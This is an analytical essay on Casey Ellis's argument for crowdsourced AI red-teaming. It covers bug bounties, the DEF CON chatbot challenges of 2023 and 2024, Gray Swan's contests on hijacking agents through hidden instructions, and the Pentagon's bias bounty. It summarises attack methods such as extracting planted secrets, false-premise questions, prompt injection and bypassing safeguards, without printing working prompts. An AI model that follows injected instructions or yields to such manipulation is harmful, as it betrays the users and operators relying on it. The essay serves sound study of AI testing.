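# Casey Ellis on crowdsourced AI red-teaming and public hacking exercises

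## Ellis's argument for testing AI with many outsiders

Casey Ellis is an Australian security entrepreneur who in 2012 founded Bugcrowd, a company that pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' systems. He argues that AI systems need the same kind of crowdsourced testing, in which the owner opens a system to many outside testers, chosen or self-selected, instead of relying on one fixed team. A related term is red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary. For AI, it covers any organised attempt to make a model produce harmful or wrong output. In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas red-teamed eight companies' language models, the software behind chatbots. The US Department of Defense later paid outsiders to look for bias in a model.

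Ellis grew up as a hacker and became a penetration tester, hired to attack clients' systems within an agreed scope and time. According to USENIX, an association for computing research, he worked at the security firm Vectra and was chief security officer at ScriptRock before he started Bugcrowd. He was Bugcrowd's chief executive until August 2017, when he became chairman and chief technology officer, as Hackett reported in *Top Hackers-For-Hire Startup Names New CEO* (2017). Stackforce's *Casey Ellis*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile, shows him as chief strategy officer from November 2023 and an adviser from October 2024, with no operational role since January 2026. Bugcrowd now lists him only as founder.

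He also co-founded disclose.io, a project that supplies free legal wording to organisations willing to accept reports of their security flaws. The wording includes a safe harbour, a promise not to treat good-faith testers as criminals. Ellis told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he began the project in "2018 or so"; the biography printed with Forcepoint's *Human vs. Super Suit*, an interview from February 2023, gives 2014. Legal protection matters to his case for crowds because few volunteers will report a flaw if they are likely to be sued for it. He says early computer-crime laws presumed that anyone hacking a computer was a bad person.

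### How a bounty works, and what changes with AI

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Ellis credits Netscape with an early one in 1995 and claims to have invented only the intermediary platform, which he described to Acohido (2023), in *Black Hat Fireside Chat*, as "a dating website for people who are good at breaking into computers".

The owner first sets the scope: which systems outsiders may attack, by what means, and how much it will pay for a flaw of each severity. A tester who finds a flaw submits a report detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it. Staff at the company or the platform then triage the report, checking its validity and severity before it reaches the people who fix flaws. They may accept a flaw that does not exist (a false positive) or dismiss one that does (a false negative). Ellis, in *Needle problem?* (2026), estimated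 that a false positive wastes an hour, while a false negative loses the bug and perhaps the goodwill of the person who reported it. Bugcrowd therefore designed its queues to avoid false negatives above almost all else, a design that came under heavy strain in 2026. If the report is valid, the company pays, usually only the first person to report that flaw. Its developers then write a fix, and the company publishes an advisory if users have to install a patch themselves.

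Most submissions earn nothing. The security company Sophos has run a public bounty on Bugcrowd since December 2017 and has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions, a little under one in five. The unpaid reports were not necessarily all worthless, since duplicates and out-of-scope finds usually go unpaid too. Total payouts can still be large. Google paid out $17 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Casey Ellis on How AI Is Reshaping Vulnerability Research and Patching* (2026), Ellis advises raising the top reward when serious reports slow down, to attract people the old reward did not tempt.

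Ellis regards attacking a chatbot as much the same craft as attacking a web application. A hacker might look for a way into the application without the password, or use ordinary language to get the chatbot to give an answer that its makers meant it to refuse. He told Forcepoint that customers had been asking Bugcrowd since about 2019 for people who could attack machine-learning systems.

The comparison is imperfect. Someone who gets into another customer's records has plainly found a flaw, but the parties to a model test have to agree on what counts as failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises doing this before testing starts. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. It reports that the leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download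 and run) produced violations on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two failed on fewer than 1%. A model can answer the same question properly nine times and badly the tenth, so one bad answer proves that the failure can happen but not how often, which makes it a weaker result than a reproducible hole in a website.

AI also has a wider range of problems worth finding than ordinary software does. Cha, Lugo and Tan, describing practice at the software company Salesforce, include harm that users cause unintentionally as well as deliberate attacks. Finding unintentional harm may take no hacking skill, which is one reason to think a broad crowd can help more with AI than with ordinary software.

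### The case for many eyes

"Many eyes, and the right incentives and frameworks, make all bugs shallow," Ellis said in ITPro's *Inside Bugcrowd's plans to “demystify” AI security with new vulnerability reporting scheme*. He was adapting the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow, meaning that if enough people examine a program, any given fault will be easy for one of them to see. Ellis added incentives, which are the money and reputation that a bounty offers, and frameworks. The frameworks include safe harbour and a shared vocabulary for flaws, such as Bugcrowd's open taxonomy, which by then covered language models. He wants many testers because there are already many attackers, so a defender does well to enlist many allies.

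He also cares what sort of people they are. He told Harris in *Dave Gerry And Casey Ellis On Tackling AI Bias* that hackers look at how somebody has built a system and their instinct is to "tip it upside down and see what it shouldn't do". A product team mostly checks that the product does what it should. He had a broader reason for valuing human testers, which he gave to Forcepoint: each person connects the dots differently, and a computer cannot easily replace that. He allowed at the time that this might change. By May 2026 he was telling Open Source Security that language models had objectively become better at discovering vulnerabilities, especially with source code to read, yet he still argues in runZero's *Bug bounties in the age of AI* (2026) that human intent and agility drive good security research. The two positions are compatible, but his claim for human testers is narrower than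 it was in 2023.

Ellis told The Stack in 2024 that AI is drawing safety and security together, as had already begun to happen with elections and cars. "The main reason that we do security is to keep users safe," he said. If a skewed or dangerous answer harms users just as a stolen password does, a company has the same reason to ask outsiders to look for such answers as for security flaws. I would accept the shared purpose more readily than a shared method, because companies pay bounties for discrete findings that can be checked, and unsafe behaviour in a model is often neither discrete nor checkable.

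Ellis said in Computer Weekly's *LLM series* that scrutiny by well-meaning hackers will improve both security and transparency, and thereby improve trust. The last step looks the weakest, because if a crowd finds hundreds of failures, the public may reasonably trust the model less, at least until someone fixes them.

Bugcrowd sells what Ellis recommends, and he spoke to The Stack just after the company had raised $102 million. He is open about this interest, and told Harris "we're biased" when discussing wider adoption of hackers' feedback. There is little reason to doubt his account of how bounties run, which rests on long practice, but his claims that crowds make AI safer or more trusted need support from people with no commercial interest. He deserves extra credence when he speaks against his own industry, as when he said on Open Source Security that not every organisation should run a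 public bounty, or wrote that "some of this is my fault" about the industry coming to compete on volume.

### Tool, target and threat

In the 2024 interviews, Ellis divided the dangers of AI into three categories. AI is a *tool* when attackers or defenders use it to reach their goal faster. It is a *target* when people probe or attack the model itself. His example was bias, for which Bugcrowd had just begun to sell an assessment. By *threat*, he meant the unintended consequences of a company connecting AI to systems it already runs, not machines turning on their makers.

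The threat worried Ellis most because companies were integrating the technology so quickly. He told The Stack that they were racing competitors to market and skipping security, which he thought differed from earlier waves of technology only in scale. Integration matters because a chatbot connected to a company's mailbox or customer records may be able to act on a bad answer as well as give one.

The danger Ellis ranked first depends on how a particular company has connected the model to its own systems, and outsiders can test that only if the company gives them access to the finished product. A public contest in which strangers question a chatbot on its own tests AI as a target, but doesn't give them that access. A bounty on a live service can provide it if the scope is wide enough.

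By April 2026, Ellis had shifted his emphasis to AI as a tool and the advantage it gives attackers. According to his *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), an attacker can launch a thousand automated attempts and still come out ahead if only three succeed. A defender has to get each change past compliance, procurement and the fear of breaking something that works. The attacker's advantage comes from repeating attempts with little effort, and the argument for a crowd of friendly testers also depends on repeated attempts.

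### How far numbers go

Take an invented example, which is not one of Ellis's. A model has a flaw, and each tester, working independently, has a 2% chance of finding it. One tester misses it with probability 0.98, and *n* testers all miss it with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

For a fixed team of 10 testers that comes to about 18%, and for a crowd of 200 to about 98%, even though no individual tester is any better at the job. The many-eyes argument is a good one for flaws of this kind, though this is the case most favourable to it.

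The argument depends on the testers succeeding or failing independently. Suppose they have only ten distinct approaches among them, each with a 2% chance of working, and that everyone who uses the same approach succeeds or fails together. Then the crowd is no more likely to find the flaw than ten independent testers, however many people join. If finding the flaw requires knowledge that none of the testers has, the crowd has no chance of finding it.

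| Testers | All independent | Ten distinct approaches | Needed expertise absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% | 0% |
| 2,000 | nearly 100% | 18% | 0% |

The most direct evidence on where real crowds fall between these columns comes from ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a platform like Bugcrowd. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. In their model, the chance of each further find is a fixed fraction of the chance of the one before. If that fraction were 0.8, a person who had found one bug could expect to find about four more. But the total number of bugs found in a programme rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers. They took this as support for the idea that each person brings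 slightly different skills and habits, which is close to what Ellis believes.

The study also found that after an initial rush, the rate of discovery fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, partly because newer programmes drew researchers away. A programme ten times as old therefore produced finds at about 40% of the rate. I think the result gives real but moderate support to the case for using many testers. Programmes with more bugs or better rewards presumably attract more researchers, which may explain some of the link between the number of researchers and the number of bugs found. The study's bugs also didn't include misbehaviour by language models.

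Bounties do give testers a reason to look in different places if only the first report of a flaw earns money. But AI may now be making their searches more alike. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), Sprague, the chief executive of HackerOne, argues that hunters who rely on the same frontier models share the same blind spots. Sprague has an obvious stake in human hunters, but the point holds regardless. Acohido reported that about 85% of the hackers who answered a Bugcrowd poll were already using generative AI in their work by 2023. How much independence they lose depends on what they use it for. Ellis told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast about a leading researcher who gives AI the tedious parts of the work and keeps the creative ones. That would reduce independence less than a thousand beginners asking the same model where to look.

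Missing expertise is harder to fix, partly because an average can hide it. Suppose each tester has a 4% chance of finding any given flaw in half of a model's flaws, while the other half require a specialist who is not there. The average chance per tester is still 2%. Two hundred independent testers will find almost all of the first half and none of the second, and another two thousand will add almost nothing. A single specialist with a 30% chance of spotting each remaining flaw would find more than those two thousand. The owner cannot tell from the reports whether the crowd has found all the flaws or lacks the knowledge to find the rest, because the reports stop in either case.

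Organisers have responded by changing who takes part. Lagonsin reported in *Gray Swan relaunches Arena with USD $300,000 challenge* (2026) that Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming contests, has more than 15,000 participants and is trying to attract people from creative and non-traditional backgrounds. Microsoft has turned to universities and regional experts for its External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar described in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). Ellis told Harris that Bugcrowd also selected its testers for the bias assessment, choosing people from its community with deep knowledge of AI and machine learning. Finding a flaw that only a pharmacist or a Yoruba speaker would notice requires recruiting people with other kinds of knowledge.

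## The 2023 DEF CON chatbot test and the White House commitments

The US government backed outside testing of AI twice in the summer of 2023. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Generative Red Team challenge, a public chatbot test, took place at DEF CON three weeks later. The test did not result from the commitments. Alan Mislove, an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote afterwards that the administration had announced it in May and that his office had helped the organisers design it.

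### What the companies promised

Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* concern outside testers. Under the first, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for every major public release of a new model within scope. They agreed to pay particular attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- help with cyberattacks
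- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The only outsiders mentioned are "independent domain experts", so a company could keep this promise by hiring a dozen biologists and security specialists, without opening its model to a crowd.

The fourth commitment is closer to what Ellis recommends. The companies accepted that a model may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming, and promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose them, including unsafe behaviour. But the companies could instead add their AI systems to their existing bug bounties, and that option does not expressly require them to pay for reports of unsafe answers as well as ordinary security holes.

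A scope clause narrowed both promises. Commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This excluded the chatbots the public was already using, and any later model that was cheaper or smaller but not more powerful. The clause contained no measure of power, so each company could judge for itself whether a new model qualified. Fifteen companies had made the commitments by the end of October, according to *White House announces executive order to manage AI risk* (Blair-Frasier, 2023).

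### How the test worked

AI Village, a group that runs machine-learning events at DEF CON, organised the challenge with SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers' release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, separately credits "participation from Microsoft", which is probably why CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* gives the number of companies as nine.

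Each participant had a laptop and 50 minutes. They chose from 21 tasks, such as extracting a credit card number planted in the model, or making it get a sum wrong or invent a law. Other tasks concerned bias, covert surveillance and answers that got worse in another language. The organisers hid which company had built each model. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation and earned points if the judges accepted it. The top three each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

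The organisers' first figures, in the slides *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show 2,244 participants and 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of those conversations and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42% (the slides give 45.39%, which does not match their totals). If everybody took a single session, the event amounted to about 1,870 hours of testing, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. A large AI company could easily pay for that many hours, but it would have had more trouble finding 2,244 people with such different backgrounds, among them 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states.

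The organisers published their final report in 2024. ITPro Today took these success rates from it:

| Task | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| Invented geography | 61% |
| Revealing a hidden card number, or granting administrator rights | more than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Treating majority and minority groups inconsistently | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable | 24% |
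| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

Participants submitted a conversation only after deciding that it had worked, so the 76% means that judges usually agreed with people who believed they had caught a mathematical error, not that the models got 76% of sums wrong. About 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission. Even that figure doesn't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because these users were trying to make them fail.

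Participants found it much easier to get falsehoods out of the models than open contempt for a group of people, and one well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 attempts. The most effective method was to ask a question that contained a false claim, which the model would often accept and elaborate on. People often ask such questions by accident. The final report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that innocent users may steer a model into telling them what they want to hear. When users gave the models aggressive content, the models mostly matched its tone and in a few cases calmed things down, but they did not further radicalise the users.

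The rates also average across very different products. According to OODA Loop, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The organisers did not label the conversations by company, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

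### Had the companies' own testers missed it?

Some participants' backgrounds led them to problems that a professional red team in California might not have thought to test for. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a politician from Oklahoma's early years as a state. CyberScoop reported that the answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found the models more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

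Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop, "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale". That explains why a company might want a crowd, but it is not evidence that this crowd found anything the companies did not know. Mislove went further and wrote that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify "novel AI risks", but gave no example, and the organisers were still analysing the results at the time.

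The broad types of failure were familiar. When AI Village (2023) announced the event, it named invented facts, bypassed safeguards and bias as known problems. A particular failure, such as the omission about Murray, may still have been new to the company responsible. To find out, somebody would need a list of the flaws each company knew about before the event, to compare with the accepted submissions, and a record of which model had produced which answer. Neither the lists nor the records are public. Companies seldom release that much even about their own exercises. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six cases of AI red-teaming and found that the organisers had published specific examples of bad behaviour in only three.

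The DEF CON results show that a crowd can find many failures quickly, but not how many of those failures the companies already knew about. In July, the companies had promised to publish the results of adversarial tests for significant new models, but the scope clause exempted existing ones. A company could show which failures were new to it by giving a third party a dated list of its known flaws before the next contest.

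### What Ellis said in 2023

Ellis was in Las Vegas that week. According to Bugcrowd's (2023) account of Black Hat and DEF CON, Ellis discussed bug submissions and delays in disclosing flaws on a DEF CON panel, and gave a talk about hacking the food supply at a smaller event. In an interview at Black Hat, Ellis cited a Bugcrowd survey in which 72% of hackers did not expect AI ever to replace human creativity, and argued that attackers would innovate past any defence built on AI. None of these remarks concerned the chatbot test. Acohido also interviewed Ellis at Black Hat, about crowdsourced security in general. No public statement by Ellis on the DEF CON test or the July commitments has come to light, which does not imply approval or disapproval.

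Ellis welcomed the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October, telling Blair-Frasier that it "underscores a robust commitment to safety, cybersecurity and rigorous testing". Ellis mostly summarized the order, mentioning the duty to share safety test results with the government, the new standards and tests, privacy and international cooperation, and called it "a proactive approach to manage AI's promise while mitigating its potential risks". Ellis did not mention crowds, bounties or outside testers.

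The order offered little support for crowdsourced testing. It defined AI red-teaming as structured testing, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'". A company could comply by using a fixed team of its own employees.

### The objections

Critics had begun to worry that policymakers were relying too heavily on red-teaming. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Axios in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* that red teams help with clearly defined problems, but that nobody had yet settled what AI models should be allowed to share. The judges at DEF CON faced this uncertainty when one participant got a model to state that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought this referred only to the profession's value to society.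 Rumman Chowdhury, a judge who leads Humane Intelligence, thought it ranked some people above others, since who gets to become a doctor is not random.

The difficulty affects some tasks far more than others. Judges would agree that a sum is wrong, and for several of the misinformation tasks the organisers required errors to be verifiable on Wikipedia. Judges had no such check for bias or excuses for abuse, so the low success rates on those tasks may reflect strict judging as well as robust models.

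David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs the security testing company ForAllSecure, told Axios that attention should move from a model's outputs to its algorithms and data sources. A visitor with a laptop can examine only the outputs. A visitor who gets a false answer in German can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the training data, the safety training or a filter added later. The developer needs to know the cause before fixing the problem. But someone had to ask an ordinary question about Murray to learn that the model would answer with a flattering biography, which inspecting the data would not have revealed.

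Brian J. Chen, Data & Society's policy director, made a more political complaint, that the rise of red-teaming had ended up "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms". He meant measures such as assessing an algorithm's effects before an organisation uses it, and giving the people affected a say in how it is run. A contest doesn't prevent either, but it is easier to stage and competes with them for money and official attention. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) extended this criticism in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drawing on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They found that the public gets to evaluate only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct part in shaping those still in development. They also credit the events with teaching people how models fail, a benefit that doesn't depend on finding new flaws.

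Feffer and colleagues were harsher, arguing that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater". They also observed that crowds working under time limits tend to choose risks that are easy to demonstrate, so harder ones may go untested. The DEF CON figures partly fit this. The organisers had designed the points system to spread people across many harms, yet three of the 21 tasks (the card number, the bad sums and the administrator rights) drew 31% of the conversations. An even split would have given them 14%. Only 2% of conversations went to the multilingual task, which the organisers had rated for experts and where people like Haupt had most to contribute.

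Cattell, who had organised the event, later objected to its name. In the 2023 announcement, Cattell had written that these models' problems would not be resolved "until more people know how to red team and assess them", and that the security field's bounties and live hacking events could be adapted to help. This is close to Ellis's argument for many eyes. A year later, in a talk abstract collected in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, Cattell called the event "the misnamed Generative Red Team". Cattell argued that much of what people now call AI red-teaming is either brand protection or safety assessment, neither of which has an adversary. Cattell still supported public testing and helped to run the next event.

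### The 2024 redesign

The second challenge, at DEF CON in August 2024, was smaller and stricter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "less flashy and more procedural" in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Participants tested a single open model, OLMo, and a filter called WildGuard, both from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. Bugcrowd supplied the system that participants and judges used to discuss the reports.

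The organisers now required evidence of systematic failure rather than single bad answers. Participants had to show that the model fell short of its model card, the document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. One claim on the card, for example, was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If the refusal rate is exactly 95%, a tester who sends 100 such questions should expect about five improper answers and has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one, so a single failure is no evidence against the card. Ten or more would be evidence, since that would happen only about 3% of the time at that refusal rate. This calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample of those the claim covers, but a tester looking for a prize has a strong incentive not to choose a fair sample.

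Hackers used to reporting one flaw at a time found this frustrating. The judges added a $50 reward for interesting single failures to the $500 reward for systematic ones, but had to restrict it by the end of the first day because people could mass-produce ways past the safeguards. One security engineer who persisted and learned to build a statistical case won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. A participant who won the prize for best single submission wrote for CSET that the organisers began to require reports in English because the judges struggled to grade other languages.

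This event came much closer to answering the question the first left open, because the developer's own staff sat on the panel. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom worked on OLMo's safety, acknowledged that participants had bypassed the safeguards in ways their programme had not accounted for. While processing reports, they also discovered that the filter was set more permissively than they had expected.

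The evidence still has limits. OLMo was less advanced than GPT-4, and the organisers had deliberately written claims that the model could not meet. They also changed the model card to rule out legal advice after a participant showed the model giving it, sometimes with invented law. But the institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, which participants had not seen, so the participant had exposed a gap in the documentation rather than an unknown danger.

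### Larger contests and closer access

Public contests have since grown. A month-long challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and 62,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Gray Swan's latest contest began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The targets are agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as browsing the web. Contestants try to hijack them with instructions hidden in material the agents will come across. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios would appear weekly until 2 November, all in simulated environments. This is closer to what worried Ellis most than testing a model in a chat window, although contestants still aren't attacking a company's own system.

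The harder targets have also changed who can take part. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the work now requires more technical skill and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The figure of about 15,000 for the community is the number of people in a chat channel, and Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people interested. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. It also runs private contests in which vetted testers, under confidentiality agreements, sometimes attack models without safeguards.

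Other organisers have kept their events small and recruited participants for their backgrounds. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an event where just over 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications. The first edition of the challenge tested for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

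Ellis had welcomed the duty to report test results under Biden's executive order, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Two leading AI companies later voluntarily gave a few outside specialists more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

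Evaluators inside a company are far more likely than DEF CON visitors to learn whether its staff already knew about a flaw. But there are very few of them, and they are AI specialists, so they are unlikely to notice what Moreno noticed about Oklahoma.

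## The Pentagon's bias bounty and Bugcrowd's AI testing services

In 2024 the US Department of Defense ran a bias bounty, a bug bounty that rewards people for demonstrating unfair or skewed behaviour in an AI model. It had a narrower focus than the DEF CON exercise, testing whether a language model treats some groups of people worse than others. Twitter had held the first bias bounty in 2021, on its tool for cropping users' photographs. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found only five such programmes by late 2024. All five used time-limited contests instead of a standing offer, and the Pentagon's $24,000 was the largest published prize pool for a single contest.

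### How the Pentagon ran its contest

In July 2023, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was looking for companies to run the bounty, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI bias bounty programs* (2023). It took on Bugcrowd and the software company ConductorAI, and opened the contest on 29 January 2024. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* gives two closing dates, 27 February from the Department and 11 March from the contest's website. Members of the public could enter without coding experience, but only from within the United States.

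Entrants typed questions into a chat window connected to an open-source language model and saw its answers, but had no further technical access. Each question had to be one the military might plausibly ask, such as which people on a list to send for officer training. The contest brief, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), limited bias to "the legal notion", a disproportionate impact on a federally protected class. The CDAO's 2023 notice had defined bias much more broadly, as any systematic error that an AI system makes because of incorrect assumptions. The legal definition gave judges a standard, but it excluded some real unfairness. A model that marked people down for their accent would not count unless the tester could connect the accent with a protected trait such as national origin.

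Keith Hoodlet, who won the contest, gives the fullest account of it in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, written under the name securingdev. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a final round. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the top three won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and qualifiers received $250. If the other 32 qualifiers received $250 each, the prizes total exactly $24,000, and the top three won two-thirds of the money.

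Hoodlet found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as men. When he asked it to choose people for medical research, it favoured young men, even though his prompt explicitly asked for a diverse group. He submitted 150 findings but does not say how many the judges accepted.

Bugcrowd's staff gave each report a priority, and ConductorAI scored it against its own rubric. Bugcrowd put about a dozen of Hoodlet's reports at priority 3, while ConductorAI's scores corresponded to the more serious priority 2. When he asked Bugcrowd to correct this, staff reclassified the reports as "Not Applicable". They also dismissed answers containing words like "might" or "likely", including some that described women as likely to be caretakers in the home. In other cases they reproduced his result but told him, without explaining why, that the client did not see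 it as bias.

This is one competitor's account, but he won, so he had little reason to exaggerate his grievances, and he praised the organisers for attempting something new. He writes that they had no taxonomy for such findings and no clear guidelines for deciding what was biased. Bugcrowd says its tasks for the Department include documenting how to classify and rank bias flaws, so the organisers were probably still working out the rules as reports came in. ConductorAI changed some of the rules just before the final round.

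No public source has come to light that names the model or gives the number of entrants, the number of reports submitted and accepted, or their severity. ConductorAI's founder called the programme "highly successful", and the Department later described it as "valuable" in a release that OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduced. Outsiders cannot check either description without the figures. This matters more than it would for a private contest because the Department had said that it might base policy recommendations on the results, according to MilitarySpot's *CDAO launches first DoD AI bias bounty*. The Department also announced a second bias bounty, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about one. The CDAO has introduced a year-long bounty, which can run longer, for ordinary security flaws in some of its public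 websites.

The CDAO later ran another crowd test of language models, this time with Humane Intelligence and without a bounty. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes how more than 200 military clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered to try three models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional patients and reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, though the Department did not say how many it had confirmed. Clinicians were a sensible choice because, unlike most hackers, they can recognise a dangerous omission in a summary. The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and to write a playbook for other parts of the Department.

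### The services Bugcrowd built

Bugcrowd (2024) launched its AI Bias Assessment on 16 April, five weeks after the Pentagon contest closed. With Bugcrowd's guidance, the customer first decides which application to test, how long to test it, how to score severity and how to structure the rewards. Bugcrowd then uses its matching software to select trusted testers who are skilled at writing prompts; the public cannot join. Triage staff rank the valid reports by bias severity. Testers are paid once the customer approves their findings, and findings with greater demonstrated impact earn more.

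The customer's approval is the weak point, because a company that might have to withdraw or retrain its model decides whether the model is biased, using a severity scale it helped to write. Ordinary bounties also give the customer the final say, but a working exploit is hard to dispute. Kucenko and colleagues, drawing on a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, warn that a platform may suppress findings or put corporate interests first because it depends on its customers. In the same report, the League criticised Twitter's scoring, which gave more points to harms affecting more people and so discouraged testers from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. A customer helping to write a severity scale could easily make the same mistake.

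Bugcrowd's examples of bias included groups missing from the training data, historical prejudice in that data, and distortions introduced by the algorithm. Testers who see only a model's answers, as at DEF CON, can seldom tell which of these causes is responsible.

Bugcrowd (2024) added AI penetration testing to its services on 1 May. A selected team looks mainly for security flaws, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions, and the extraction or poisoning of training data. The method follows Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, an open list of flaw types with default severity ratings. Its language-model entries draw on a top-ten list from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and on flaws that hackers had reported to Bugcrowd.

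Bugcrowd's *AI red teaming for safety & security* advertises testing for prompt injection, exposure of sensitive data, "excessive agency" (a model with more power to act than it should have) and data bias. Default severities suit some of these flaws better than others. Leaked customer records are serious in almost any product, but a preference for men's names might be trivial in a program that writes stories and unlawful in one that screens job applicants. That may be why Bugcrowd lets each customer decide how severe bias is. Ellis told ITPro that the taxonomy was meant to simplify conversations about scope and impact, but acknowledged in Computer Weekly that "on its own it's simply a taxonomy".

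OpenAI's public bounty, also on Bugcrowd, was narrower than either service. When the bounty opened in April 2023, OpenAI offered to pay for security holes in its websites, ChatGPT and its API. It excluded harmful answers from the models because it reasoned that such problems are not separate bugs that can be fixed one at a time. In 2025 OpenAI began paying vetted applicants for ways around its biological safeguards, but in separate contests. The original exclusion somewhat weakens Ellis's argument, since one of Bugcrowd's best-known AI customers thought an ordinary bounty was unsuited to the failures most specific to AI.

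### Is an undeclared bias like a zero-day?

Ellis told Harris that the bias contests are like the hunt for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who must fix them. He referred to a policy, without naming it, that requires a public-facing model to have a model card declaring its known biases. Contestants look for biases not listed on the card, and he called such a bias "effectively almost the same as a zero day vulnerability in that dataset".

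The comparison works best for someone deciding whether to use a model. An employer who knows that a model undervalues applicants with career gaps can keep it out of recruitment, but cannot take precautions against a bias that nobody has reported. The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a declared bias. A card warning that the model "may reflect social stereotypes" would technically cover almost every bias in it without helping the employer.

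Zero-days and biases also do harm in different ways. A zero-day does harm when an attacker finds it, so companies have a reason to keep it secret until they have a patch. A biased recruitment model harms applicants in everyday use, and they are worse off if the company doesn't disclose the bias. That is a reason to publish findings of bias sooner than security flaws, yet Bugcrowd's assessments are private.

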